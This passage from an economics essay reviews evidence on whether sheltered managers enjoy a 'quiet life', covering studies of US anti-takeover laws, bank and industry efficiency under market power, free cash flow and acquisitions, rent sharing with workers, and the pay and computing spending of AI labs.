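Catan and Kahan also checked when firms had actually gained protection. Even ignoring poison pills, Bertrand and Mullainathan's method gave the wrong date for 10.5% of a sample of 2,391 firms. For example, New York's law at first covered only firms with their main place of business in the state, which excluded 52 of the 184 firms in the sample that were incorporated in New York. When pills were taken into account, the share with a wrong date rose to 66%.

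Some of the errors came from out-of-date records. Bertrand and Mullainathan knew only where each firm was incorporated in 1995. They checked 200 firms and found that three had changed their state of incorporation, but Catan and Kahan found that about 12% of their sample had done so between 1985 and the mid-1990s. Firms can choose their takeover law by choosing where to incorporate.

The unprotected firms were also a poor comparison. Directors and officers owned 28% of the typical firm in states that never passed a business combination law, against 15% in states that did. Managers with larger stakes may respond differently to a recession. Bertrand and Mullainathan had partly addressed this by repeating their tests using only states that eventually passed a law. The changes in closures, openings and productivity remained, but the rise in production wages became too small to distinguish from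 chance.

Catan and Kahan re-ran three other studies of takeover laws, on company debt, managers' shareholdings and bond yields, and the effects disappeared in all three. They did not re-run Bertrand and Mullainathan's. The shareholding study had compared firms in different states without accounting for managers in some states having always owned less, a mistake that Bertrand and Mullainathan avoided. Even so, Catan and Kahan concluded, in the version published in the *Stanford Law Review* in 2016, that "decades of empirical studies have yielded little empirical knowledge."

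Karpoff and Wittry (2015), in *Institutional and political economy considerations in natural experiments*, found another problem with the early years of the data. Until 1982, 38 states had an earlier kind of takeover law that was even tougher on raiders and allowed state officials to hold up a bid. The Supreme Court struck down one such law in June 1982, which in effect ended the rest. A study that starts in 1976 and counts every year before a business combination law as unprotected therefore misclassifies the years when these earlier laws protected managers. The last column of the table avoids this problem by starting in 1987, and its estimates for wages and plants are smaller but in the same direction. Choosing different years within the data doesn't fix the poison pill problem as neatly, because Delaware's managers had pills throughout 1987–95.

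Karpoff and Wittry then re-ran tests on seven measures from company accounts, controlling for other takeover laws, court rulings and the firms that had lobbied for protection. For four of the seven, the effect of business combination laws was no longer statistically significant. For five, the main effect was among the lobbying firms, whose protection was not accidental. Atanassov's result also changed. Patents no longer fell after business combination laws, except at the few firms that had lobbied for those laws, but they did fall after laws endorsing poison pills. Karpoff and Wittry therefore thought his conclusion about takeover protection and innovation might be right even though he had picked the wrong law.

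### What newer methods found

Baker (2023), in *State Antitakeover Provisions Don't Actually Do Much*, re-examined the seven measures using Karpoff and Wittry's data. Some of his results supported the original studies. When he corrected the records of where firms were incorporated, the effects of business combination laws generally became more statistically significant, so outdated records do not explain them. The controls for legal history had moved several estimates across the conventional threshold for significance, but he found that they changed the estimates very little, by amounts that could be due to chance.

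The results looked worse when Baker followed firms year by year. If a law causes a change, firms covered by it and firms not covered should follow similar trends before it passes and diverge afterwards. He found that many of the differences had begun before the law, did not appear within five years of it, or were too imprecise to interpret.

He also corrected a flaw in the usual version of difference-in-differences, which uses already protected firms as the comparison for firms that gain protection later. Suppose a law adds another point to costs each year after it passes, and one state passes it in 1985 and another in 1988. Between 1987 and 1989, costs rise from 2 to 4 points above normal in the first state and from 0 to 1 in the second. Comparing the two changes suggests that the 1988 law *reduced* costs by a point, although the law raised costs in both states.

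Bertrand and Mullainathan used this kind of comparison, and the flaw matters here because their estimates grew with time. It often makes growing effects look smaller than they are, so it doesn't imply that their estimates were too large. Only new estimates can show whether their findings hold. Baker's new estimates of how business combination laws affected the seven measures were nearly all close to zero. A later version of the paper, *The Dubious Impact of State Antitakeover Provisions* (Baker 2025), reaches the same conclusion.

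Baker's result is weaker than the title of his 2023 paper suggests, because his estimates are imprecise. For laws endorsing poison pills, one of his final estimates ranges from a 2.9-point fall in return on assets to a 1.5-point rise. That range includes both no effect and a fall of the size Giroud and Mueller reported for business combination laws. He also used company accounts, which do not show wages or plant closures, so he did not test Bertrand and Mullainathan's most distinctive findings.

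The conflicting results for debt show how unreliable the older estimates are. Debt is supposed to discipline managers because interest payments leave them less cash to waste, so protected managers should want less of it. An early study by Gerald Garvey and Gordon Hanka found that firms cut their debt after states passed anti-takeover laws, but Karpoff and Wittry's published estimates, which Baker reproduced, show debt rising. Another reason for doubt is that so many studies have used the same laws. Karpoff and Wittry had counted 81 by 2018. Even if the laws had no effect, about one test in twenty would appear to find one, and journals are less likely to publish the tests that find nothing.

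### Could managers have felt safer anyway?

Karpoff and Wittry argued that the laws could still matter. They pointed out that using a poison pill can damage a director's reputation and career, so a board may hesitate to use one, and a state law might then offer protection with less risk to its directors. Baker answered that a business combination law also works only if the board refuses the raider, and that shareholders would resent that refusal as much as they would a poison pill. His answer is persuasive for a board that already faces a bid, but less so for one that never has to act because the law has deterred raiders.

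The number of takeovers is also an imperfect test of how safe managers are. Managers who feel secure may run the company less well, which makes it a more tempting target, so bids might stay as frequent as before even though each had become harder to win. Managers also respond to the danger they perceive. A chief executive who believed the new law had made the job secure might run the company differently, whether or not lawyers agreed. The finding that protected executives lived longer would fit this account well, since worry depends on what people believe. But that finding relies on the same laws and the same comparison between states, so it isn't independent evidence that they are a sound test.

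Some managers lobbied for the laws, but that doesn't show they expected much from them. In Catan and Kahan's example, either a pill or a business combination law alone would raise the chance of beating a raider by 15 points, and there is a 10% chance that a court will make the board give up its pill but leave the law in place. The law then adds only 1.5 points. That may be worth a lobbyist's fee, but it would hardly change how managers run their companies.

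Share prices are better evidence of the laws' effects, because investors had money at stake. Giroud and Mueller found that prices fell by 0.32% on average, and an earlier study of laws passed before 1987 found a fall of about 0.47%. But two studies of Delaware's law, which passed after poison pills were clearly legal there, found no reliable effect. This suggests that investors worried about takeover laws mainly where managers did not already have a pill.

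Delaware's law gave managers little protection, and its firms made up about 45% of Bertrand and Mullainathan's sample. If managers had responded to real protection in the same way, the estimates should have been clearly larger without Delaware. In the table, they are the same or smaller. So either Delaware's managers relaxed because of a weak law, or the estimates reflect something other than protection.

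Legal advice to Delaware companies at the time makes the first explanation harder to believe. Late in 1988, months after the state passed its law, Delaware courts limited the use of poison pills in two rulings. Martin Lipton, a leading takeover defence lawyer, wrote to his firm's clients that the rulings were "a dagger aimed at the hearts of all Delaware Corporations" and that they might have to consider moving to another state. Managers who took his advice seriously would have felt less safe in the year when the studies count them as newly protected. The state's supreme court criticised the rulings the following year, so the alarm may not have lasted, and the advice is little evidence of how managers elsewhere felt.

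### Which findings survive

The evidence does not support the claim that business combination laws reduced profits in the average firm. The fall in return on capital was fragile in Bertrand and Mullainathan's own study, and Baker could not find a reliable fall in return on assets. The evidence also does not support the claim that the laws reduced patents, though the link between patents and poison pill laws is still worth investigating.

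The fall in plant closures and openings is the best remaining evidence of a quiet life. It is large, appears in all four samples in the table, and comes from comparing plants within the same state. The fall in closures is stronger evidence than the fall in openings, because openings had already diverged before the laws. But nobody in this dispute has repeated the plant study with corrected dates and newer methods, and the dates are wrong for most firms if Catan and Kahan are right about pills. The same problems apply to the small fall in productivity, and the rise in production wages is even weaker evidence.

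The evidence against empire building is also weaker than it first appears. Bertrand and Mullainathan found that protected firms did not grow, and concluded that the average manager was not trying to build an empire. That follows only if the laws gave managers more freedom to do what they wanted. If the laws changed nothing, the lack of growth is not evidence of what managers would have done with more freedom.

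Giroud and Mueller's comparison between industries remains plausible but unconfirmed. Baker tested averages across all industries, which could hide a large effect in the concentrated ones, but Giroud and Mueller date protection the same way Bertrand and Mullainathan do, so their study has the same errors. It is also the only one of these studies that bears on market power, and it does so indirectly, by testing how firms already sheltered from competition respond to protection from takeovers. Comparing the costs of firms with and without market power is a more direct test.

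## Do firms with market power run less efficiently?

Comparing costs at dominant firms with costs at other firms can be a badly misleading test of whether market power makes firms less efficient, because efficient firms tend to win market share. Imagine two towns with two bakeries each. In the first, both bakers make a loaf for $2 and each has half the customers. In the second, one baker has learned to make a loaf for $1.60, has cut the price and now sells 90% of the town's bread. The average loaf costs $2 to make in the first town and $1.64 in the second. Comparing the towns could lead someone to conclude that dominance makes bakers efficient, but the baker in the second town became efficient first. The economist Harold Demsetz argued in 1973 that market structure often arises this way.

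Newcomers also tend to enter markets where the incumbents are wasteful and avoid those where they are efficient. Both effects make market power look better for efficiency than it is. Closures can bias the comparison the other way. If the least efficient firms close sooner in competitive markets, the survivors there will be more efficient on average, even if no manager works harder.

### Banks that forgo profit

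Banks suit this kind of study because they sell much the same products in many separate local markets. In *The Efficiency Cost Of Market Power In The Banking Industry*, Berger and Hannan (1998) estimated how well American banks controlled their costs in more and less concentrated markets, using a sample of banks that held over two-thirds of the country's banking assets. After allowing for differences in region, state regulation, size and corporate governance, they found that banks in concentrated markets were significantly less efficient. Across the industry, the extra costs came to several times the loss from high prices, as Leibenstein had predicted.

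Berger and Hannan (1994), in the working paper of the same name, described high prices as a "cushion" that lets a bank neglect its costs without going out of business. They also suggested that this might be why mergers between neighbouring banks had generally not made them more efficient. A merged bank may save money by being larger but lose those savings because it faces less competition.

Reverse causation is unlikely to explain their main result. If efficient banks had taken over their markets, concentrated markets would have had lower costs. The measure of efficiency is a more serious worry, because it counts any cost the researchers cannot explain as waste. A bank that keeps more branches open or answers the telephone faster will look wasteful unless the data record the better service. Stigler raised the same objection to Leibenstein's evidence from factories.

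Concentration is also only a rough guide to market power. A more direct measure is the Lerner index, which, as Shaffer and Spierdijk (2019) explain, compares a firm's price with its marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit:

Lerner index = (price − marginal cost) ÷ price.

The index is zero under perfect competition and rises with the margin. Slack lowers it by raising costs, so a wasteful bank seems to have less market power than it has. Suppose a bank charges $100 for a service that it could provide for $80. Its index should be 0.2. If its managers let the cost rise to $95, the index falls to 0.05, and the bank appears to face fierce competition.

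Koetter, Kolari and Spierdijk (2012), in *Enjoying the quiet life under deregulation?*, adjusted the index to include the rents that banks had forgone. In the example, they would use the $80 that the service should have cost. For a large sample of American commercial banks, the adjusted indices were significantly higher than the ordinary ones and rose over time. To deal with reverse causation, they used instrumental variables, which isolate differences in market power that come from an outside source. They rejected the quiet life hypothesis for costs but found support for it for profits.

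Those two findings can both be true. A test of cost efficiency measures whether a bank handled its existing business at the lowest possible cost. A test of profit efficiency also covers whether the bank chose the right business and charged the right prices. Suppose a bank has revenue of $100 million and costs of $90 million, and no other bank could have done the same work for less. Its managers could have earned another $6 million by renegotiating old loans and visiting new customers, but didn't bother. The bank is perfectly cost efficient, but it earned only $10 million of a possible $16 million in profit.

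Hicks had this second kind of loss in mind, so the profit test is closer to his idea. But it is harder to interpret, because a bank that turns down risky loans at high interest rates will look inefficient in good years and sensible in bad ones. Diego Restrepo-Tobón disputed the finding in a 2014 paper that repeated the original title and added "not quite".

Studies of banks elsewhere disagree. Eggoh examined 63 banks in seven West African countries between 2004 and 2016 and found that market power reduced cost efficiency. Maudos and Fernández de Guevara, in *The cost of market power in banking*, found the opposite in 15 European Union countries between 1993 and 2002. They estimated the social loss from banks' market power at 0.54% of GDP in 2002, and concluded that the gains from reducing that power would exceed the loss of cost efficiency. When researchers measure market power by margins,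 low costs automatically raise the measure, which could produce a result like the European one even if market power had no effect on efficiency. The evidence from banks therefore supports the quiet life hypothesis only slightly, and it points more to missed profit than to high costs.

### When Brazilian ore reached Chicago

A sudden change in competition that firms did not cause gives a cleaner test. Schmitz (2005), in *What Determines Productivity?*, found one in the iron ore mines of Minnesota, Michigan and Canada. For nearly a century, mines around the Great Lakes had supplied the region's steelmakers without foreign competition, because shipping ore there from abroad cost too much. A Brazilian mine that could sell in Europe would ship to Chicago only if the price there covered the longer voyage:

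Chicago price needed = European price + extra cost of shipping to Chicago.

In 1994, for example, Brazilian ore pellets sold for $38.03 a ton in Europe. Shipping them from Brazil cost $6.50 a ton to Europe and $24.35 to Chicago, so local mines could charge nearly $56 a ton in Chicago before Brazilian ore could compete on price.

In the early 1980s, steel production slumped on both sides of the Atlantic, and the price that Brazilian mines received for ore bound for Europe fell by over 25%. Using the 1994 figures, a fall of that size would cut the safe price in Chicago from $56 to about $48. Brazilian pellets would have cost over 20% more than local ones in Chicago in the late 1970s, but over 20% less a few years later. Ore makes up only about a tenth of the cost of steel, so the mines had done little to cause the slump. Owners shut all eight of Minnesota's pellet mines, at least temporarily,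 while they considered closing them for good.

Output per hour changed little in the 1970s, but between 1980 and 1987 it doubled in the American industry and rose about as much in the Canadian industry. Canadian mines also came to produce nearly 60% more ore from the same fuel, power and supplies. Their total factor productivity, which compares output with all inputs combined, peaked in the 1980s at 48% above its 1981 level.

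Closing bad mines contributed at most 7% of Minnesota's gain in output per hour in any year, while improvements inside the mines that stayed open contributed at least 73%. New technology is an unlikely explanation because investment was at a record low. Mines in Australia and Brazil, which were under much less pressure, made very few gains.

Schmitz attributed most of the improvement to changes in work rules. Before the crisis, the rules barred machine operators from replacing a fuse or a wiper blade. Repair workers belonged to nearly 30 job categories, and a welder might have to wait for a pipefitter to do something the welder could have done. About half the workforce at many mines did repairs. At Minntac, the largest mine in Minnesota, managers calculated that they could do without two repair workers for every five operators who looked after their own machines. Repair work there fell from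 50–55% of all hours to about 28%. The old rules also wasted fuel because the furnaces that baked the pellets stayed at 3,000 degrees Fahrenheit while other machines stood idle.

This is strong evidence that shelter from competition can allow waste, but weaker evidence that managers had an easy life. Schmitz had little information on how managers fared. Workers received attractive pay and benefits, and local towns collected a tax of about 10% of a mine's value. In *Mining Surplus*, Greenwood and Weiss (2013) model business and unions as sharing the surplus. Schmitz also doubted that workers had used the work rules to take part of their share as easier work, because giving workers a rest does not require leaving the machines idle. He suggested that the two sides may have been unable to agree on how to divide the savings from changing the rules, or to trust each other to keep a bargain. Managers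 who accepted the rules did at least avoid a fight with the union.

The mines had competed with one another all along, but they all dealt with the same union and towns. Inland Steel opened a new mine in the late 1970s under essentially the same union contract and taxes as everyone else. Local rivalry put little pressure on costs because every mine had much the same slack, so a count of firms would have overstated the competitive pressure.

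Determined owners can remove slack without new competition. In July 1986, new owners of Robe River, an Australian iron ore mine, replaced its senior managers and abruptly abolished its restrictive work rules. The Australian industry was not in crisis, and its other mines did not do the same for many years. Robe River's output rose by about 75% over the next five years, and its labour productivity tripled. The mine had been able to survive despite the waste because it was sheltered from competition, but the previous owners had also tolerated it.

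The Great Lakes mines were in unusual danger, so their response may be a poor guide to the effects of milder competition. Schmitz notes that large American railroads barely loosened their work rules after the government deregulated trucks and trains in the 1980s, and he takes this as a sign that the pressure on them had not grown much. In a 2010 review, he and Thomas Holmes looked at other industries where competition had changed dramatically. Productivity rose in nearly all the cases where competition had increased, and much of the gain came from plants that survived. Such reviews may overstate the usual effect, since economists are more likely to study an industry after something remarkable has happened to it.

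Stephen Nickell's 1996 study used a broad sample of about 670 British companies rather than dramatic episodes. He found that productivity grew faster at companies with more competitors or lower rents, and that a larger market share was associated with lower productivity. However, a broad sample is more open to reverse causation.

### Did firms improve, or did the bad ones close?

*Why Is Productivity Correlated with Competition?* (Backus, 2020) used the American ready-mix concrete industry to distinguish plants becoming more productive from unproductive plants closing. Concrete starts to harden once a plant loads it into the truck, so plants compete only with their neighbours, and the country has hundreds of separate markets for nearly the same product. The census also recorded output in cubic yards. Revenue would have been a misleading measure, because a plant that charged monopoly prices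 would have looked productive.

In a simple comparison, concrete plants in markets with one standard deviation more plants per square mile were about 3% more productive. Backus then looked only at differences in crowding that came from local demand, measured by building permits and spending on roads. Such demand attracts concrete plants to an area whether or not the existing plants are well run. The estimate rose to 4%, as one would expect if efficient plants had been deterring rivals, causing the simple comparison to understate the benefit of competition.

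That benefit could still have come from customers leaving bad plants. Suppose two plants have productivity scores of 90 and 110. If each makes half the concrete, the market's score is 100. If the better plant's share rises to three-quarters, the score rises to 105, although neither plant has improved. In general,

market productivity = average plant productivity + gain from better plants having larger shares.

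Backus found that about 94% of the link between competition and market productivity came from differences in the average plant's productivity. The rest came from more productive plants having larger market shares, and was too small to distinguish from zero.

Closure of the worst plants would also raise average productivity, so Backus tested for this in two further ways. He modelled each plant's decision to stay open and corrected his estimates for it. He also compared plants at every level of productivity, since closures should mainly remove the least productive plants and leave the top of the range unchanged. Neither test suggested that closures explained the link, even though about a third of plants disappeared between five-yearly censuses.

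Backus found signs that plants in competitive markets were more specialised and used more managerial inputs. This doesn't show that managers in quiet markets were taking it easy. Specialisation can raise output without anyone working harder, and plants that spend more on management don't necessarily have more diligent managers.

Japan permits local cartels of concrete producers. *The Impact of Cartels on Productivity* (Imahie, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) examines those on the island of Hokkaido, where cooperatives set common prices and divided up orders. Between 1993 and 2004, the cartels in eight of the markets studied collapsed. Productivity at the plants in those markets rose by an average of 14 to 19%, depending on the statistical method, compared with plants in markets where the cartel held. The plants that had been least productive improved most, and they also cut jobs, which looks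 like a reduction in slack.

Some of that gain may have come from plants being busier. A plant that makes more concrete with the same mixer and staff will look more efficient even if nobody changes how it works. When Imahie and colleagues adjusted for how fully each plant used its capacity, the estimates fell to between 6 and 9%, and only one of the three was even marginally significant. The adjustment may go too far, because better management would also let a plant produce more from its capacity. The true effect could lie between the two sets of estimates.

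If the quiet life hypothesis is right, plants should also become less productive after a cartel forms, but the researchers found no significant change. They suggest that managers relax slowly because they do not trust a new cartel to last. That is plausible, but the test was weak. Only three markets without a cartel were available for comparison throughout, and the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a substantial fall in productivity.

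### Managers' practices and car dealers' mistakes

In a 2007 study, Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen tried to measure what managers do directly, rather than infer it from productivity figures. Interviewers scored about 730 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany on 18 practices, such as setting targets, tracking performance and rewarding good work. Poor management was more common where competition was weak and in family firms that had passed control to the eldest son, so weak competition was only part of the explanation.

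With Carol Propper and Stephan Seiler, they later applied the same approach to English public hospitals. Governments there avoid closing hospitals where they expect a close election, so these areas have more hospitals for reasons unrelated to management quality. The researchers used this difference to estimate that one more nearby rival raised a hospital's management score by about 0.4 standard deviations. More heart-attack patients also survived. Competition for patients can evidently improve management even in hospitals that have no shareholders to profit from it.

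Huffman, Pierce and colleagues (2026), in *Competition and Anomalies Redux*, examined one decision at thousands of American car dealerships. Each year from 2017 to 2019, a large manufacturer offered its dealers two bonus contracts, one with an annual fee of $20,000 and one with higher bonuses and a fee of $40,000. In the last two years, the $40,000 contract paid twice the bonuses of the $20,000 one. A dealer who could earn $50,000 in bonuses on the cheaper contract, and so keep $30,000 after the fee, would have kept $60,000 on the other. A dealer who expected to lose money should have signed neither. The cheaper contract therefore made sense only for a dealer willing to give up expected profit to reduce risk.

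Among dealers who signed up, 20% of yearly choices turned out to be wrong, and a wrong choice cost $18,453 on average. Dealers had to choose before they knew their sales, so some wrong choices were reasonable bets, but many were predictable from past sales. The researchers estimated that dealers would choose wrongly 16% of the time in a perfectly competitive market and 34% of the time in a monopoly. The monopoly estimate is less certain because few dealers in the sample were near-monopolists.

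The estimates hardly changed when Huffman and colleagues excluded every dealership that had closed during the three years, so competition seems to have improved the choices of dealers who stayed in business. They found similar results when they followed the same dealers as local competition changed, though the estimates were statistically significant for only two of their four measures of competition. They thought the most likely explanation was that dealers with few rivals were less attentive. The most common mistake was choosing the cheaper contract when the more expensive one would have paid more, which could also reflect the cautious form of the quiet life.

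Both owners and hired managers may have made these mistakes, since the dealerships ranged from family businesses to parts of listed companies. That still fits Hicks's argument, which does not require a conflict between managers and shareholders.

Even in the most competitive quarter of the sample, dealers chose wrongly 17% of the time, and each wrong choice cost about as much as elsewhere. Closures were no more common where competition was stronger. This fits poorly with Alchian and Friedman's view that wasteful firms cannot survive competition, although three years may be too short for many of them to fail.

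## If managers do not idle, where does the surplus go?

The wasteful mines and inattentive car dealers fit Hicks's picture of people who don't try very hard because they don't have to. In the late 1950s and 1960s, several economists proposed that managers free from shareholder control would work hard, but at making the firm bigger.

### Managers who want a larger firm

William Baumol suggested in 1959 that executives maximise sales, as long as profit is high enough to keep shareholders content. The monopolist in the earlier example makes the most profit, 1,600, by selling 40 units at 60 each, which brings in revenue of 2,400. If shareholders will settle for 1,575, a manager who wants to maximise sales will sell 45 units and raise revenue to 2,475. The price falls from 60 to 55, so shareholders lose only 25 while buyers gain about 212, a benefit they would not get if the manager were idle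 instead.

Robin Marris argued in 1964 that managers pursue growth rather than sales. To grow faster, a firm has to take on weaker projects and spend more to win customers, so beyond some rate growth lowers the value of its shares. Managers who enjoy growth will accept a lower value until the firm becomes so cheap that a raider might buy it and dismiss them. Protection from takeover should therefore make firms grow faster. Bertrand and Mullainathan found no such increase after states passed anti-takeover laws, though the laws may have protected managers too little to test the idea.

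Oliver Williamson, also in 1964, thought managers wanted staff, perks and money for projects of their own choosing. If he was right, a sheltered firm would have an oversized head office and would cut it back in a bad year. Bertrand and Mullainathan found extra head-office staff, which fits his theory better than the other two.

### Cash without good projects

Jensen (1986), in *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, explained that managers' taste for size would do the most damage in firms with free cash flow, the cash left after a firm has funded every investment it expects to pay for itself. Managers of larger firms have more power and usually more pay. Firms also tend to reward middle managers with promotion, which requires new posts. Managers need free cash flow to act on these motives.

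Suppose a firm takes in $100 million and its good projects cost $60 million, leaving $40 million in free cash flow. If managers invest this in projects worth 70 cents per dollar, they destroy $12 million of value. Shareholders would prefer to have the cash. But paying it out shrinks what managers control, and the next time they want to expand, they may have to ask investors for money and answer their questions.

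Managers who promise higher dividends can cut them later, so Jensen thought debt was a stronger commitment. The firm borrows, hands the proceeds to shareholders, and must then pay its lenders every year or risk bankruptcy. If those payments take the whole $40 million surplus, managers have nothing left to waste. But if income falls to $90 million in a bad year, the firm would have to give up good projects to pay its lenders.

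Jensen's main example was the oil industry. Crude prices rose tenfold between 1973 and the late 1970s, but people then used less oil and the industry needed to shrink. The ten largest oil companies still had cash flows of $48.5 billion in 1984. They kept exploring, although by one estimate each dollar spent on finding and developing oil brought in only about 60 to 90 cents. Mobil bought a retailer, and Exxon bought a maker of office equipment. Between 1975 and 1981, oil companies' share prices tended to fall when they announced more exploration, while those of other industrial firms tended to rise when they announced more investment.

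A firm can earn a large rent and still have no free cash flow if it has enough good projects to absorb the money. Jensen therefore thought debt mattered less for fast-growing firms with profitable projects, which must regularly go back to investors for money and so let them judge the firm's plans.

He reported that he had found no data inconsistent with his theory, but that is partly because the theory fits so many outcomes. For example, it predicts that takeover targets will have done either badly or exceptionally well. The oil companies are also an imperfect test, because high prices both brought in cash and changed the value of exploration. A better test would look at firms that received money without any change in their prospects.

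### Eleven firms that won in court

In *What do firms do with cash windfalls?*, Blanchard, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer (1994) studied companies that had won money in lawsuits. They started with 110 companies that had won or lost awards, then excluded cases where the dispute affected the current business or the sum was small, which left eleven winners. Several had sued the telephone company AT&T over unfair practices that had hurt products they no longer made. The median award, after tax and legal fees, was worth 22% of the firm's assets. The median firm had a market value of only 52 cents for each dollar of assets in its accounts, which suggests that it had few good projects and should have returned the money to investors.

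| What changed after the award | Median, as a share of the award |
|---|---|
| Spending on acquisitions | 101% |
| Extra cash pay for the top three executives | 16% |
| Extra share buybacks | 15% |
| Extra long-term borrowing | 15% |
| Extra investment in existing operations | 6% |
| Extra dividends | 0% |

Each figure is a separate median, and some firms also borrowed, so the rows don't add up to 100%. The acquisitions figure counts all purchases over several years, not just the increase. The median firm had already spent 10% of its assets on acquisitions in the four years before the award, so some of the buying would probably have happened anyway.

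Many purchases had little to do with the firm's existing skills. DASA, a maker of telephone equipment, bought oil wells and a debt collection business, and UNC, a uranium producer, went into pilot training. When firms bought back shares, they usually bought out large shareholders who might have challenged the managers. Berkey Photo's largest shareholder held a 16% stake and was planning to raise it to 45%. Three months later, Berkey paid more than the market price to buy the shareholder out.

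Blanchard and colleagues concluded that managers were trying to keep their firms alive and independent, with themselves in charge. Three firms that made no significant acquisitions merged with other companies within three years, so a manager who left the cash in the bank might well have lost the job. This motive is close to that of a manager who wants a quiet life, even though the purchases look like empire building. The sample was only eleven firms, several of them in serious trouble, so we can't tell from it how common this is. Managers of a company with better prospects might have less reason to make such purchases.

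### Oil money and corporate shopping

*Cash Flow and Investment* (Lamont, 1997) studied the opposite case, a sudden loss of cash. After oil prices collapsed in 1986, the non-oil businesses of 26 companies with oil operations cut investment compared with others in their industries, by an average of about 1.5% of sales. The fall in oil prices should not have had this effect if these businesses had funded their investment independently. The cuts were concentrated in businesses that the rest of the company had subsidised in 1985, which suggests that oil money had been supporting weak operations.

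Schnure (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and Investment*, doubted that the companies had run short of cash. Total cash flow rose at six of the 26, and another seven cut total investment by far more than their cash flow had fallen. The group's holdings of cash and securities grew by over 25% to $31.5 billion, and more than half bought back shares that year. Schnure thought they had cut investment because good projects had become scarcer. He also questioned whether the non-oil businesses had been overspending before the crash. Only 13% of them had invested more than their pre-tax income in 1985, against 69% of comparable firms.

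His figures seriously undermine the claim that the companies couldn't afford to invest. They weaken Jensen's argument less, because raiders were attacking oil companies in the mid-1980s, and managers with plenty of cash may have dropped weak businesses to keep the raiders away.

Jarrad Harford's 1999 study of 487 deals between 1977 and 1993 is the best-known evidence that cash leads to bad acquisitions. According to Lie and Liu's *Corporate Cash Holdings and Acquisitions* (2018), Harford found that firms with excess cash were more likely to buy other companies, and that investors reacted worse to their deals. Lie and Liu repeated the analysis on 2,785 deals between 1985 and 2015 and found no sign that cash led firms to buy more. Investors did react worse to cash-rich buyers, but the pattern was clear only when the buyer paid entirely in its own shares. In those deals, a buyer with an extra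 10% of its assets in cash had a share price reaction about 0.6 percentage points worse.

This fits poorly with the idea that managers were wasting spare cash, since in these deals they kept the cash and paid in shares. Lie and Liu suggest that investors became suspicious when a firm with plenty of cash chose to pay in shares, because its managers might know that the shares were overpriced. Operating performance also improved more after deals by buyers with more cash. *Cash-rich Acquirers Do Not Make Bad Acquisitions* likewise disputes the older view.

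A large bank balance is a poor measure of free cash flow, though, because prudent firms also save for bad years. These findings count against a simple rule that cash causes bad deals. They are weaker evidence about firms with spare cash, few good projects and secure managers, the kind Jensen worried about.

### Sharing with the staff

Managers can also spend slack on the people around them. *Do Entrenched Managers Pay Their Workers More?* (Cronqvist, Heyman and colleagues, 2007) studied 285 listed Swedish companies between 1995 and 2002, using records on about 585,000 workers. Some Swedish shares carry many more votes than others, so a chief executive can control a company while being entitled to only a small part of its profits.

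Chief executives who held more votes than all the other large shareholders together paid about 5% more, or $1,900 a year, to workers with similar education and experience. A larger claim on profits was associated with lower pay, by 2.5% for an extra 14.7 percentage points of the profits. On these estimates, a controlling chief executive with a right to roughly 30% of the profits would pay no more than one who owned no shares. This is consistent with generous pay costing managers more when they are entitled to a share of the profits.

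In the version they published in 2009, Cronqvist and colleagues report that the extra money went especially to employees close in rank to the chief executive, those who worked near headquarters, and members of combative unions. Pleasant colleagues and easy wage talks are what Hicks and his successors meant by a quiet life. The study's weakness is that votes and profit rights usually went together. If the researchers left either one out of the analysis, the effect of the other disappeared, so the result depends heavily on the executives for whom the two differed.

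Workers may also get a share of rent because the firm needs them. *Who Profits from Patents?* (Kline, Petkova and colleagues, 2019) compared American firms that received initial approval for their first patent application with similar firms that were initially rejected. Among the applications that looked most valuable, initial approval raised the firm's surplus (the combined earnings of workers and owners) by about $12,400 per worker a year. Workers' pay rose by about $3,700, or 30 cents of each extra dollar. Employees who had been at the firm since the application got 61 cents, and still got 48 cents when inventors were left out.

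Pay for new recruits did not change. It should have risen too if approval had led the firm to hire better people, or if the market price of such workers had gone up. Kline and colleagues concluded that firms were paying to keep experienced staff. They estimated that replacing one would cost about a year of a new recruit's pay. The typical firm had only 17 workers, so large companies may share less of their surplus. A manager who cared only about profit would also pay to keep experienced staff. Such pay is slack only when managers pay more than they need to keep people, as the Swedish executives seem to have done.

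### What AI researchers earn

OpenAI gave its employees an average of $1.5 million in stock-based pay in 2025. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, calls this the highest figure of any technology start-up in history. TechSpot puts the staff at about 4,000, which implies a total of some $6 billion, and reports that the average was 34 times what 18 other large technology companies typically paid before going public. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*, these awards came to 46% of OpenAI's revenue, compared with about 6% at the other companies. Calcalist reports that some researchers and engineers also received one-off bonuses of several million dollars. The average may hide large differences between a few famous researchers and everyone else.

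Quartz attributes the pay to fierce competition for scarce talent. Employees may instead be taking a share of the rent that investors expect the lab to earn. Suppose a researcher would add $10 million a year to the value of any of three labs. The labs will bid her pay up towards $10 million, and she will capture most of the rent from her work without any manager being generous. Now suppose she would add $10 million at her present lab, where she knows the systems, but only $4 million elsewhere. The market price of her talent is then $4 million, and any pay above that is a share of the rent.

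The patent study suggests comparing the pay of long-serving staff with that of equally able recruits. If the long-serving staff earn much more, and would lose the difference by moving to a rival, the lab is probably sharing rent with them. If rivals would match their pay, the lab is paying the market price. Average pay at one company can't distinguish the two cases. In both, the money a lab must pay to keep its researchers isn't available for its leaders to spend on safety or anything else.

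### Is more computing an empire?

Labs also spend heavily on computing capacity, which is harder to judge than Exxon's move into office equipment. A lab that builds data centres becomes larger and gives its leaders more to control, as the growth theories predict. But labs also need computing to train better models and serve more customers, so a lab that cared only about profit might grow just as fast. The money counts as free cash flow only if the data centres should not be expected to pay for themselves, which depends on revenue years ahead.

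Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion and will be worth $60 billion if demand for AI takes off and $2 billion if it doesn't. With a 20% chance of success, it is worth $13.6 billion on average and is a sound investment. With a 10% chance, it is worth only $7.8 billion on average, less than it cost. In both cases the data centre will most likely end up worth $2 billion, so the outcome alone would not prove whether the managers had been careful or had been building an empire.

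A data centre may also pay for itself by taking customers from another lab. If every lab builds for this reason, the industry may build far too much even though each lab's shareholders approve of its plans. That would be wasteful, but managers would not be spending shareholders' money on their own taste for size.

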